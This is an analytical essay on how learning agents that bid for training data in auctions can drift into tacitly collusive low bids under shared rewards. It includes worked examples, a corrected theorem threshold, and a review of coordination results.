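# Low bids and collusion among learning agents that buy data at auction, and the designs meant to prevent them

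## How learning agents bid for data

A bidding agent is a program that places bids in auctions on behalf of one buyer. Online advertisers have used such programs for years. An advertiser sets a budget and a goal, and the program decides how much to bid for each chance to show an ad. Researchers have applied the idea to buying data for machine learning, where several companies may want to train models on the same hospital's records and each can use an agent to bid. Many of these agents use reinforcement learning, which means they try bids, observe what they win and shift towards the bids that did well. When several of them learn in the same auctions, they can settle on bids far below what competition would produce, and the data's owner earns less.

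Most of the direct evidence on how learning agents bid comes from two systems, both a few years old. *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes MAAB, which was built for advertising auctions at Alibaba. *Competitive-Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang and Yu, 2023) proposes MARL-AFL, a closely related system for auctions in which the buyers want data. A larger and newer literature, through late 2026, studies pricing software whose prices end up too high. Its findings partly carry over to buyers, for whom the corresponding problem is bids that are too low. They don't carry over fully because auctions have payment rules and budgets that a shop does not have.

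### Buyers, owners and the auctioneer

Federated learning trains a model on data that stays with its owners. *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The buyer sends the current model to the data owners, and each owner trains it on its own records and returns the updated version. The buyer then merges the updates into one model and repeats the cycle until further rounds bring no improvement. The buyer therefore pays for the owners' computing power and bandwidth as well as the use of their data.

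Data owners have costs and risk some of their privacy when they take part, so they need to be paid, although much early work assumed they would take part whenever asked. An auction is one way to find the price. It has three parties. Data buyers (the papers call them "data consumers") want a model and have a budget. Data owners sell, and may set a reserve price below which they refuse. The auctioneer collects the offers, picks the winners by a fixed rule and tells them what they owe.

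Most research on such auctions has used the reverse auction, in which one buyer announces a task, data owners compete for it, and the lowest suitable offers win. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, a 2025 taxonomy of the field, still lists it as the most common type. A lone buyer has nobody to collude with, so collusion among buyers hardly comes up in this work. Tang and Yu (2023) objected in *Utility-Maximizing Bidding Strategy for Data Consumers in Auction-based Federated Learning* that an open marketplace will have many buyers competing for the same owners. They designed a bidding method, Fed-Bidder, for the forward auction, in which buyers bid and the highest bid wins. An owner with suitable data signals its interest, and the auctioneer announces the offer to all buyers. Each buyer estimates what that owner would add to its model and bids accordingly. A buyer stops bidding and starts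 training once it has recruited enough owners or spent its budget. *FedCDC* (2025) describes a similar market in which buyers bid at regular intervals.

(The vocabulary can mislead. The 2025 taxonomy casts the server, which here is the buyer, as the seller in a forward auction. In MARL-AFL and Fed-Bidder the owners sell.)

The designer of a market with several buyers has to either deal with collusion or assume it won't happen. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026), which proposes a market for privacy-protected data, assumes that buyers do not collude.

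### What the winner pays

Suppose three buyers bid 10, 4 and 2 for one owner's data. The buyer that bid 10 wins under every rule considered here. It pays its own bid, 10, in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid, 4, in a second-price auction.

The generalised second-price auction extends the latter rule to several ranked items, such as the advertising slots on a page of search results. Each winner pays the bid just below its own, so with two slots the same three bidders would pay 4 per click for the top slot and 2 for the next. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006), the source of these numbers, showed that the generalised rule is the same as the second-price auction when there is only one slot, but that with several slots bidding one's true value is no longer an equilibrium in general. MAAB and MARL-AFL both use the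 generalised rule by name, but in their formal models one bidder wins each auction and pays the second-highest bid, which is the ordinary second-price rule.

In a second-price auction, a buyer's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a single auction without a budget, the buyer can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it. In a first-price auction, that bid would leave no profit, so every sensible buyer bids less than its value. In the textbook case, two buyers whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 each bid half their value in equilibrium. Bidding half of one's value is therefore competitive in that first-price auction but would be suspiciously low in a second-price auction.

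The rules also differ in who can lower the price. In a first-price auction, the winner can pay less by bidding less. In a second-price auction, only the losers can lower the price, and a loser gains nothing in that auction from doing so. It has a reason to bid less only if it benefits later or shares in the winner's success.

### The bidding problem as a game

A data buyer takes part in a long run of auctions with one budget, and what it spends now it cannot spend later. Wen and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov game, a setting in which several agents act at the same time, each sees only part of the situation, and the next situation depends only on the present one and on what they all do. In symbols the game is

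$$\langle S, P, \{Z_i, O_i, A_i, r_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states and $P$ gives the probabilities of moving between them. For each of the $n$ agents, $Z_i$ determines which observation from $O_i$ the agent receives, $A_i$ is the set of bids it can make, and $r_i$ is its reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

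An episode, a day for instance, has $T$ auctions. Before auction $t$, agent $i$ observes

$$o_i^t = (B_i^t,\; v_i^t,\; T-t),$$

that is, its remaining budget, the value of the current offer to its buyer, and the number of auctions left. It then bids $b_i^t$. Let $x_i^t$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. A winner collects the reward $r_i^t = v_i^t$, a loser collects nothing, and with $p^t$ for the second-highest bid the budget becomes

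$$B_i^{t+1} = B_i^t - p^t x_i^t .$$

The agent aims to maximize the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Tang and Yu use the same observation, reward and budget rule for MARL-AFL, with data owners in place of advertising slots.

The payment $p^t$ reduces the agent's budget but does not enter its reward. Money left at the end of the day is therefore worth nothing to the agent, and a low price helps only by leaving more for later auctions. Suppose an agent has 10 left and two auctions to go, for owners whose data is worth 5 and 8 to it, and the best rival bid is 6 both times. It can afford only one, so it should skip the first and win the second, collecting a value of 8. If the best rival bid were 4 both times, the agent could win both, paying 8 in total and collecting a value of 13. An agent whose budget never runs short has no such reason to want low prices, and no reason to stop bidding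 at the item's value.

Tang and Yu's Fed-Bidder has a different objective, the value of a data owner minus the bid, so each unit saved counts as a gain.

### How the agents learn

The agents in both systems use Q-learning. Its central object is a function $Q_i(o,b)$, the agent's running estimate of how much reward it will collect from now on if it observes $o$, bids $b$ and bids as well as it can thereafter. After each auction the agent moves the estimate for the bid it made part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

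$$Q(o,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(o,b) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(o',b')\,\right].$$

The bracket holds the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best bid in the next situation $o'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Estimates for bids the agent did not make stay the same, even if they are out of date.

An agent that always made the bid with the highest estimate would never find out whether another was better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent bids at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise makes the bid with the highest estimate. Designers often let $\varepsilon$ shrink during training. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$ for pricing agents that remember past prices and a constant rate for those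 that do not.

With few situations and few actions, $Q$ fits in a table. The pricing experiments that made this field known have two sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, so each agent's table has 225 rows and 15 columns. Budgets and values vary too finely for that, and MAAB and MARL-AFL replace the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network, whose parameters $\theta_i$ training adjusts so as to shrink the squared error

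$$\left(r_i + \gamma \max_{b'} Q_i(o_i',b';\hat\theta_i) - Q_i(o_i,b_i;\theta_i)\right)^2 .$$

To keep training stable, the agent stores past auctions in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of them, so that a streak of similar auctions does not dominate. It also computes the target in the error from an older copy of the network, whose parameters $\hat\theta_i$ it updates only occasionally.

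All of this theory assumes a single learner in a stationary environment. An independent learner applies it anyway, training its own $Q_i$ and treating the other bidders as part of its environment. But the other bidders are learning too, so the value of a given bid drifts as their bids change, and the replay buffer fills up with results from when they bid differently.

### Low bids with and without collusion

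Explicit collusion rests on an agreement. Sellers use it to raise prices. A buyers' cartel conspires to lower them below the competitive level, according to *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (May and Lee, 2022), a background note for the OECD. In tacit collusion, firms depart from competitive prices in a jointly profitable way without agreeing or communicating, because each sees that its own profit depends on how the others respond. Competition law targets agreements, and tacit collusion is legal according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey.

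Economists disagree about whether prices above the competitive level are enough to count as collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) describes two positions. Harrington requires a scheme that rewards firms for keeping to the collusive price and punishes them for departing from it. Abada and colleagues answer that high prices harm consumers whatever produced them. Bichler and his co-authors side with Abada and colleagues, and call any lasting supra-competitive outcome "algorithmic collusion", provided that nobody designed the algorithms to produce it.

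The second definition appeals to data owners because a low payment hurts them equally whatever its cause. But the right remedy depends on the cause, and prices can favour one side of a market without any collusive strategy. Edelman and his co-authors give an early example from first-price advertising auctions. Suppose there are two slots and three advertisers, who value a click at \$10, \$4 and \$2. The first uses a robot that revises its bid at once, while the others revise theirs by hand, at most once a day. The second advertiser knows that the robot will top any bid it makes, so it bids just enough to stay ahead of the third. The price of a click then stays at about \$2, and would do so even if the top two advertisers valued clicks far more highly.

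Learning itself can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes "spontaneous coupling", a statistical link between learners that arises when algorithms are slow to discover how profitable the competitive action is. It can arise even among agents that have no memory of their rivals and so cannot punish them. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) raises the possibility that high prices may also come from agents that have simply failed to learn the best strategy.

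These cases are hard to tell apart. The best-known evidence for punishment comes from Calvano and colleagues, who forced one of two trained pricing agents to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found the same pattern in 1,024 pairs of agents trained in the same kind of market. But when they forced one agent to raise its price, which if anything helps the rival, the rival still responded with a cut in 960 pairs. They also computed the most profitable way for an agent to deviate from the high prices. The agent gained 17.5% on average, so the threat of losses was not keeping prices high. When they matched agents from different training runs, with learning switched off, coordination fell by about 80%. The agents did keep prices high, but mostly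 without the punishment scheme that others had inferred.

MAAB-type bidding agents are even less able to punish rivals. They observe a budget, a value and the time left, but not what rivals bid. They can detect a rival's bid only through the price they pay when they win. If these agents bid low together, retaliation is unlikely to be the reason.

### Low compared with what

The usual yardstick is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, the set of prices or bids from which no participant would gain by moving alone. The single round matters. In a game that repeats without end, patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes as equilibria, including very collusive ones, and Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, note that the literature therefore measures against the one-round game. Many studies report the result as an index,

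$$\frac{\bar p - p^{N}}{p^{M} - p^{N}},$$

with $\bar p$ for the average price, $p^N$ for the Nash price and $p^M$ for the monopoly price. In the market of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso these last two are about 1.47 and 1.93, the agents settled near 1.78, and the index is 0.67. For buyers it would run downwards, from the competitive bid to the one that suits them best as a group. Without a reserve price that is close to zero.

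With budgets the competitive bid is itself hard to pin down. Fed-Bidder gives an idea of how far it can fall without any collusion. Suppose a buyer's chance of winning with bid $b$ is $b/(c+b)$, where $c$ reflects how stiff the competition is. The best bid for an owner of value $s$ is then

$$b = \sqrt{c^2 + \frac{s\,c}{\lambda+1}} - c ,$$

where $\lambda$ is zero if the budget is ample and grows as money gets tight. With $c=1$ and $s=8$ the best bid is 2 when money is no object and 1 when $\lambda$ reaches 5/3. That buyer offers an eighth of what the owner is worth to it, and it is coordinating with nobody.

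A bid far below value therefore proves little by itself. Here, a low-bid outcome means a lasting pattern of bids well below the level predicted for competing bidders with the same values and budgets. MARL-AFL's experiments compare it with other bidding methods but do not compute an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues' two-agent experiment uses agents that each train on their own winnings as the baseline. This is a reasonable substitute for the equilibrium, but these agents are also learners and may bid above or below it.

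### Revenue and social welfare

Auction results can be measured by revenue or by social welfare. Revenue is the total buyers pay, which goes to the platform in advertising and to the data owners in a data auction. MAAB and MARL-AFL define social welfare as the total value buyers win, without subtracting what they pay or counting what owners receive. Tang and colleagues use a broader definition in their survey, adding the buyers' value minus their payments to the payments owners receive minus their costs. The payments cancel in that sum, so neither measure of welfare shows whether prices are low.

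Welfare depends on which buyer wins and revenue depends on the price, so one can rise while the other falls. Suppose an owner's data is worth 10 to one buyer and 4 to another. The second buyer has a large budget and a reward that ignores payments, so it bids 11 against the first buyer's 10. It wins and pays the losing bid of 10, which makes welfare 4 and revenue 10. If both instead bid low, the first 2 and the second 1, the first buyer wins and pays 1. Welfare rises to 10 and revenue falls to 1.

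Wen and colleagues ran an experiment with two agents, comparing agents that each trained on their own winnings with agents that trained on their combined winnings. With ample budgets, and across three ways of dividing the money between the agents, joint training raised welfare from 57, 56 and 58 to 64 each time. Revenue fell from 69, 85 and 71 to 28, 26 and 30. If the two measures share a scale, the competing agents were paying more than their winnings were worth, so part of the fall may reflect less overbidding. Even so, revenue fell by more than half in each case, which the welfare figures alone don't show.

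Economists can justify leaving payments out of a measure of total welfare when a lower price only moves money from seller to buyer and destroys nothing, as May and Lee explain. In many real markets, a lower price also destroys value, because sellers with rising costs supply less and some trades that would have benefited both sides never take place. May and Lee cite an estimate for a buyers' cartel in American meatpacking in the early 20th century. The cartel lowered volumes and raised prices for consumers, and farmers lost substantially more than consumers did. Data owners who earn too little can likewise stop offering their data. In the models behind MAAB and MARL-AFL, the next item comes up for auction whatever the last one sold for, so no owner ever leaves and the welfare figure can't fall for that reason.

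## How a shared reward teaches bidders to bid low

A losing bidder in a second-price auction normally has no reason to help lower the price, but a shared reward gives it one. If every agent trains on the agents' combined winnings, a loser gains when the winner has money left for later auctions, and it can leave the winner more by bidding less. Platforms that had no interest in lower prices introduced shared rewards to stop their agents from bidding against each other so hard that advertisers as a group lost out.

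### Why platforms share the reward

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a case from Alibaba in 2018. Zhao and colleagues had trained an agent that bid well for a single advertiser in search results. But the platform runs thousands of such agents at once, and each agent's bids affect the conditions the others face. When each agent bids only to benefit its own advertiser, the agents push up costs until the whole group does worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore rewarded each agent for the purchases it won for its own advertiser plus the purchases that all advertisers won, and tested the result on 1,000 competing ads.

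Adding an agent's own winnings to the total is a fairly weak remedy. Suppose an item is worth 0.9 to one buyer and 0.6 to another. If the second buyer's agent outbids the first, its own winnings rise by 0.6 and the total falls by 0.3, so its reward still rises by 0.3. In a single auction where budgets don't limit bids, an agent trained on this sum lets its rival win only if the item is worth less than half as much to it as to the rival.

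*Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Jin and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that all received the same reward, the group's total, as well as agents that each trained on their own winnings. Jin and colleagues kept budgets tight, noting that merchants with unlimited budgets would raise their bids to the highest level allowed. They also assumed that each merchant would spend its whole budget, which makes it hard to notice agents that have learned to spend less.

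Wen and colleagues compared the same two kinds of training in their two-agent experiment. They drew the agents' values for each item from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1. (Read literally, that makes almost a third of the values negative, so the results are better for comparing the two kinds of training than as amounts.) They varied the total budget $B_0$ and the fraction $r$ of it that went to agent 1, which gives budgets of

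$$B_1 = rB_0, \qquad B_2 = (1-r)B_0 .$$

In each setting they trained the agents for 50,000 episodes, then recorded agent 1's winnings, social welfare and revenue.

With individual rewards, the richer agent took most of the items. When it had 70% of the money, it won items worth a total of 39, 38, 41 and 36 at the four budget sizes, while the poorer agent won 20, 16, 17 and 22. Both drew their values from the same distribution, so only the money can explain the gap. Wen and colleagues call the richer agent an "oligarch". Welfare also falls, because the oligarch buys many items that were worth more to the other agent. A data market could easily have the same problem if a large company and a small one bid for the same hospital's records and the large company's agent has no reason to hold back.

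### Only the order of the bids counts

Training both agents on the total takes care of this, since an agent that outbids a rival with a higher value now lowers its own reward. But the total has a property that makes it a poor guide to prices. Write $w(t)$ for the buyer that bids highest in auction $t$. Leaving the discount factor aside, the shared reward over an episode is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{w(t)}^t .$$

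The bids affect this sum only through $w(t)$, which depends only on their order. If the buyers all multiply their bids by the same number $k$ between 0 and 1, the same buyers win the same items, and every payment shrinks to $k$ times what it was. Lowering all bids this way therefore does not reduce the shared reward and can increase it, because the money saved may allow a buyer to win a later item that its budget had ruled out.

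Two buyers, A and B, each have a budget of 1 for four second-price auctions. A values the items at 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, and B values them at 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. Neither can bid more than its remaining budget. The table compares the outcomes when both bid their full values and when both bid a tenth of those values.

| Auction | Values (A, B) | Bids at full value | Winner and price | Bids at a tenth | Winner and price |
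|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6 | A pays 0.6 | 0.09, 0.06 | A pays 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.9 | B pays 0.4 | 0.06, 0.09 | B pays 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | B pays 0.4 | 0.09, 0.06 | A pays 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.2 | A pays 0.2 | 0.06, 0.09 | B pays 0.06 |

If the buyers bid their full values, A has only 0.4 left by the third auction and loses an item that it values more than B does. B then has too little left in the fourth. The total value is 3.0 and the sellers receive 1.6. If the buyers bid a tenth of their values, every item goes to the buyer that values it most, so the total rises to 3.6, but the sellers receive 0.24.

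The buyers did not need to bid that low. If both bid half their value, the total is also 3.6 and the sellers receive 1.2. Any common fraction below five sixths gives the same total, even a hundredth, which leaves the sellers with 0.024. Budgets explain why the agents should bid below full value, but in this example they don't explain why bids should fall to a tenth rather than stop at a half, because the shared reward is the same at both levels.

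Nothing in a shared reward pushes bids back up. Suppose both buyers bid a tenth of their value and B switches to bidding 0.1 every time. B now wins all four items, which are worth 3.0 to it instead of the previous 1.8, and pays only 0.30 for them. An agent trained on its own winnings would soon learn to do this, A's agent would raise its bids in response, and prices would climb. Under a shared reward, the same switch cuts B's reward from 3.6 to 3.0. In a longer episode, where agents don't know what will come up for sale or how much money they'll need, they also have a slight reason to bid even lower, since spare money sometimes helps and never hurts.

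Guan, Wu and colleagues (2021) described much the same problem with Alibaba's earlier shared-reward systems in *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search*. They warned that extremely low bids don't reduce the advertisers' total profit and make it easy to stay within cost limits. They showed mathematically that, to maximize total sales in an auction, every ad should bid in proportion to the sales it is expected to bring, with one common multiplier. Any positive multiplier produces the same ranking, so even very low bids can maximize total sales. To fix the multiplier's size, they added a requirement that total payments reach a set fraction of total sales. In training, they enforced it by comparing payments with those under an older bidding method and penalizing a departure in either direction.

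They also pointed out that advertisers who set their own bids help keep prices up, but that this protection weakens as more of them hand bidding to an agent. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 48 advertisers that can all run the same bidding algorithm, and it includes a floor price to keep them from colluding on low bids.

### What happened to revenue

Wen and colleagues' two-agent experiment supports this argument. At the largest budget, sharing the reward cut revenue from 69–85 to 26–30, even though welfare rose.

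Their explanation is that the agents learned to bid low to save budget, but that is probably only part of the reason. The same total budget had covered payments of 85 when the agents competed, so the agents that shared a reward must have left around two thirds of their money unspent, although leftover money earned them nothing. These agents bid much lower than the budget required, as one would expect if the reward stays the same once bids are low enough that budgets no longer matter, and the agents have no reason to raise them again.

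The shared reward did work as its designers intended. Items went mostly to whichever agent valued them more, and a larger budget counted for less. At the four budget sizes, the agent with 30% of the money won 20, 25, 28 and 30 instead of 20, 16, 17 and 22. The richer agent's winnings fell from 39, 41 and 36 to 35, 33 and 33 at three of the sizes and stayed at 38 at the fourth.

A shared reward also has a drawback for buyers, because the reward exists only in training. When an agent gives way because another buyer values an item more, the agent's score may rise, but its client still doesn't get the item. If one client's values are always a little lower than everyone else's, a fully shared reward can leave that client with almost nothing. Wen and colleagues therefore looked for a method between the two kinds of training.

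### Dividing the reward by bid size

Their solution splits the total among the agents according to how much each one bid. Agent $i$ receives $\alpha_i R^t$, where $R^t$ is what all the agents won in auction $t$ and

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,b_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,b_j/\tau}} .$$

This is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the shares depend on the bids. Suppose two agents bid 3 and 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the higher bidder receives 98.2% of the reward and the lower bidder 1.8%. At a temperature of 4 the split is 62.2% to 37.8%, and at 100 it is 50.5% to 49.5%.

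At very low temperatures, the highest bidder, who is also the winner, gets nearly all of the reward, so each agent is in effect training on its own winnings. At very high temperatures, all agents get equal shares whatever they bid. Dividing the total equally doesn't change how the available bids rank, so this is equivalent to the fully shared reward.

Between these extremes, the rule gives bidders a reason to bid higher that a fully shared reward lacks, because a higher bid earns a larger share. The winner can raise its bid without paying more. The loser can also raise its bid a little without changing who wins, which makes the winner pay more but immediately gives the loser a larger share of the reward. This incentive works against the budgets, which push bids down. Wen and colleagues intended something like this, since they wanted the reward to reflect revenue as well as welfare, and higher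 bids usually mean higher revenue.

Tang and Yu's MARL-AFL uses the same formula to divide the reward among agents that bid for data owners. Tang and Yu also adopted Wen and colleagues' main setting, a temperature of 4, and warned that the resulting cooperation might lead buyers to lower their bids together. The effect of that temperature depends on the scale of the bids, because the formula uses only the difference between bids divided by the temperature. Wen and colleagues' agents choose bids between 0 and 5, so even the largest possible difference gives the higher of two bidders only 78% of the reward. If bids ran from 0 to 100, a difference of 20 would give the higher bidder 99%, and the same temperature would make the agents close to fully competitive. A marketplace that copied the temperature but quoted prices in another currency would therefore train its agents on a different reward.

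### What the theorem proves

Wen and colleagues back up the rule with a theorem about two agents in a single auction, with values $v_1 > v_2$ and bids between $b_{min}$ and $b_{max}$. They call the relation between the agents cooperative if agent 1, which values the item more, bids at least as much as agent 2. Otherwise they call it competitive. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the relation is cooperative at any temperature if $v_1 \ge 2v_2$, and that for closer values it is cooperative if

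$$\tau \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2v_2/v_1 - 1)}{b_{min}-b_{max}} .$$

The proof compares the best results agent 2 could hope for in the two cases.

If agent 2 lets agent 1 win, the item brings in $v_1$. In the proof, agent 1 wins ties, so agent 2 gets its largest share, $v_1/2$, by matching agent 1's bid exactly.

If agent 2 wins, the item brings in only $v_2$. Its share is largest when it bids the maximum and agent 1 bids the minimum, which gives it

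$$\frac{v_2}{1+e^{(b_{min}-b_{max})/\tau}} .$$

Giving way is at least as good as winning when

$$\frac{v_1}{2v_2}\left(1+e^{(b_{min}-b_{max})/\tau}\right) \ge 1 .$$

Take values of 1 and 0.8 and bids from 0 to 5. The formula in the theorem puts the threshold at $\log(0.6)/(-5)$, or about 0.10. But the last line of the proof requires $e^{-5/\tau} \ge 0.6$, which holds only if $\tau$ is at least 9.8. The published threshold is upside down. Solving the inequality correctly gives

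$$\tau \;\ge\; \frac{b_{min}-b_{max}}{\log(2v_2/v_1-1)} .$$

A calculation at a temperature of 4 supports this. Agent 2 can get at most 0.5 by giving way, but up to 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.62 by winning, so it should compete, even though 4 is far above 0.10. The behaviour near $v_1 = 2v_2$ also supports this. As agent 2's value falls towards half of agent 1's, the published threshold grows without limit, yet at exactly half, any temperature is enough under the theorem. The corrected threshold falls smoothly to zero.

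The theorem's general conclusion, that higher temperatures make agent 2 more willing to give way, holds despite the error. But the error matters when choosing a temperature, as the next table shows for bids between 0 and 5. The last column follows from the corrected inequality.

| Temperature | Largest share the higher of two bidders can get | Agent 2 gives way if its value is at most this fraction of agent 1's |
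|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 62% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 51% | 0.98 |

By this measure, agents with similar values still compete at a temperature of 4, and only a much higher temperature makes them sort themselves reliably by value. The last column overstates how readily agent 2 gives way at the lowest temperatures, because the proof assumes that agent 2 can match agent 1's bid exactly and collect half the reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that exact ties are rare, and that agent 2 may therefore compete as the temperature approaches zero even when its value is less than half of agent 1's.

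A more serious limitation, separate from the algebra, is that the proof compares the two cases by picking both agents' bids to suit agent 2, even though agent 2 doesn't control agent 1's bid. Agent 1 does best by bidding the maximum whatever agent 2 does, because it then wins the item and takes the largest share it can get. Agent 2 can no longer win, so it also bids the maximum to enlarge its share. In the example, both agents end up bidding 5 for an item worth at most 1, at every positive temperature. This counts as cooperative under the theorem's definition because agent 1 wins the tie.

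The theorem therefore concerns which agent bids more. It covers a single auction without budgets, where saving money has no use, and the only equilibrium of its model has the highest possible price. Bids fall because of budgets and the long series of auctions, both of which the theorem leaves out, so only experiments can show how far bids fall at a given temperature.

### Temperatures tried on Alibaba's data

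Wen and colleagues trained and tested their agents on a log of Alibaba's search ads from six hours on 18 November 2020. The log contained 705,140 chances to show an ad, and they sampled one in 150 for training and the same number for testing. They could not feasibly train an agent for each of millions of advertisers, so they grouped the advertisers by goal (clicks, sales or additions to a shopping cart) and trained one agent per group. They measured each group's winnings as a percentage of the most it could have won, and defined welfare as the sum of the three percentages.

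The first experiments compared individual rewards with a fully shared reward, using three training runs for each. When the groups had equal budgets, welfare was practically the same under the shared reward (104.3) as under individual rewards (104.1), but the sellers' revenue fell 23%, from 86.8 to 66.9. The buyers' side had no gain distinguishable from noise. With unequal budgets, there was more dominance to correct, and sharing the reward raised welfare from 99.6 to 103.0, but revenue fell 38%, from 85.0 to 52.9.

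With equal budgets, the standard deviation of revenue between runs was 1.2 under individual rewards and 10.2 under the shared reward. The standard deviation of welfare under the shared reward was only 2.3. Three runs are too few to be sure, but one would expect this pattern if the shared reward determines who should win and leaves the price to chance.

Another experiment varied the temperature. It again used unequal budgets, but had a shorter training run and left out the bar agents that MAAB adds to keep bids up. With individual rewards, revenue was 79.3 and welfare was 99.6. At a temperature of 2, revenue was 74.8 and welfare was 101.2. With a fully shared reward, revenue fell to 57.5 and welfare was 101.9. A little sharing thus achieved most of the welfare gain while reducing revenue by about 6%, compared with 27% for full sharing.

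Welfare was highest, at 103.1, at a temperature of 4, but it differed little among the three shared settings, and Wen and colleagues treat them as nearly equal. The figures fit the corrected threshold better than the published one, which would put a temperature of 2 well inside the cooperative range for most pairs of values. The comparison is loose because the simulation has three agents with budgets, while the theorem covers two agents without budgets.

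The temperature experiment suggests that a designer can avoid much of the fall in revenue by sharing less of the reward, but it doesn't show which temperature would suit a data market. Each Alibaba agent bids on behalf of a large group of advertisers and sees results averaged over all the auctions in a minute, whereas a few companies bidding for data from a few dozen hospitals would have far less to learn from.

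### Buyers that coordinate on purpose

Learning agents with a shared reward have to find low prices by trial and error. Economists can use theory to predict how far prices would fall if someone coordinated the buyers deliberately. An agency could coordinate them if it bids for several clients and knows what each item is worth to each of them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets*, studied such an agency for clients that want to maximize profit, meaning value minus payment, within a budget. They proved that the agency never needs to enter more than one client with a positive bid, because setting the losing clients' bids to zero means the winner pays the same or less and no client is worse off. The agency still has to choose which client to enter. If it picks the one with the highest internal bid, every client gains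 when budgets are equal and values are similar, but in other cases stronger clients can gain at the expense of weaker ones. Chen and colleagues designed a second method that uses a separate set of internal bids to choose the representative, so that every client does better than it would by bidding alone.

The group doesn't become timid towards outsiders. Under the method that Chen and colleagues start from, a client with value $v$ bids

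$$\frac{v}{1+\xi}$$

and adjusts $\xi$ so that its money lasts to the end. When clients stop driving up each other's prices, they spend more slowly, $\xi$ falls and their bids rise. In the symmetric case, the group wins more items from outsiders than its members would separately.

MAAB's agents maximize value rather than profit. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest theory for such buyers, but it replaces the fixed budget with what advertisers call a return-on-spend constraint, which requires each buyer to get at least a dollar of value for every dollar it spends over the whole run of auctions. A buyer can then overpay for some items as long as it makes up the difference on others, so bidding above value becomes sensible.

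Their coordination rule is simple. In each auction, the member that values the item most bids, and the others bid zero. Whether this makes members better off, counting value minus payment, depends on

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[(v_{(N-1)} - d)_+ - (d - v_{(N)})_+\right],$$

where $v_{(N)}$ and $v_{(N-1)}$ are the highest and second-highest values among the $N$ members, $d$ is the best outside bid, and the subscript $+$ means that negative amounts count as zero. The first term is the saving when the runner-up would have set the price and now the outside bid does. The second is the loss a member can make if it bids too high and beats an outsider at a price above the item's value.

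With four members and all values and outside bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, the saving averages 0.2 per auction and the loss at most 0.033, so $\Delta$ is 1/6. Guan, Zhang and colleagues proved that if $\Delta$ is zero or more, every member gains at least $\Delta/N$ per auction on average under any bidding algorithm that never bids below value. If $\Delta$ is negative, coordination leaves members worse off under at least one such algorithm.

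That result assumes that members draw their values from the same distribution. So does their next one, which concerns the total value the group wins. For a common family of learning algorithms, coordination does at least as well in the long run as separate bidding, whatever the sign of $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is zero or more, no other way of coordinating can do better. The proof has a striking consequence for the bids themselves. The algorithms bid

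$$b = \left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)v$$

and lower $\lambda$ whenever they are running a surplus. Coordination produces such a large surplus that $\lambda$ sinks towards zero and the active member's bid grows without limit. An owner in such a market would see one extravagant bid, a row of zeros and a low price.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues report both the group's total value and its value minus payments in their simulations, so we can calculate what the group paid. With four members and evenly spread outside bids, the group's payments fell from 0.85 per auction to 0.50, while the value it won rose from 0.77 to 0.80. Across the six simulations with invented data, payments fell by between 22% and 77%. In each of them, the coordinated group won nearly every item and paid what the outsiders had bid, so its payments almost exactly matched the average outside bid, which was 0.50 in the example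 above.

Two further simulations used prices from a public log of advertising auctions and made the outsiders much stronger by multiplying their bids by a random factor between 1 and 2. The group's payments rose by about 17% in these simulations because it won many more items than before. These figures cover only the group's payments, not the sellers' total revenue. They show that coordination among buyers doesn't always reduce what they spend if strong competitors remain outside the group.

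Wen and colleagues' two-agent experiment had no outside bidders, so a perfectly coordinated pair would have paid nothing. The agents still paid 26 to 30, probably because neither knew which of them should win. Each saw only its own value for an item, so their bids had to differ enough for the item to go to the agent that valued it more. In the Alibaba simulation, the agents chose from 21 bids spaced 0.25 apart. If they had all chosen from the lowest two or three, ties would have hidden the difference between a good match and a poor one.

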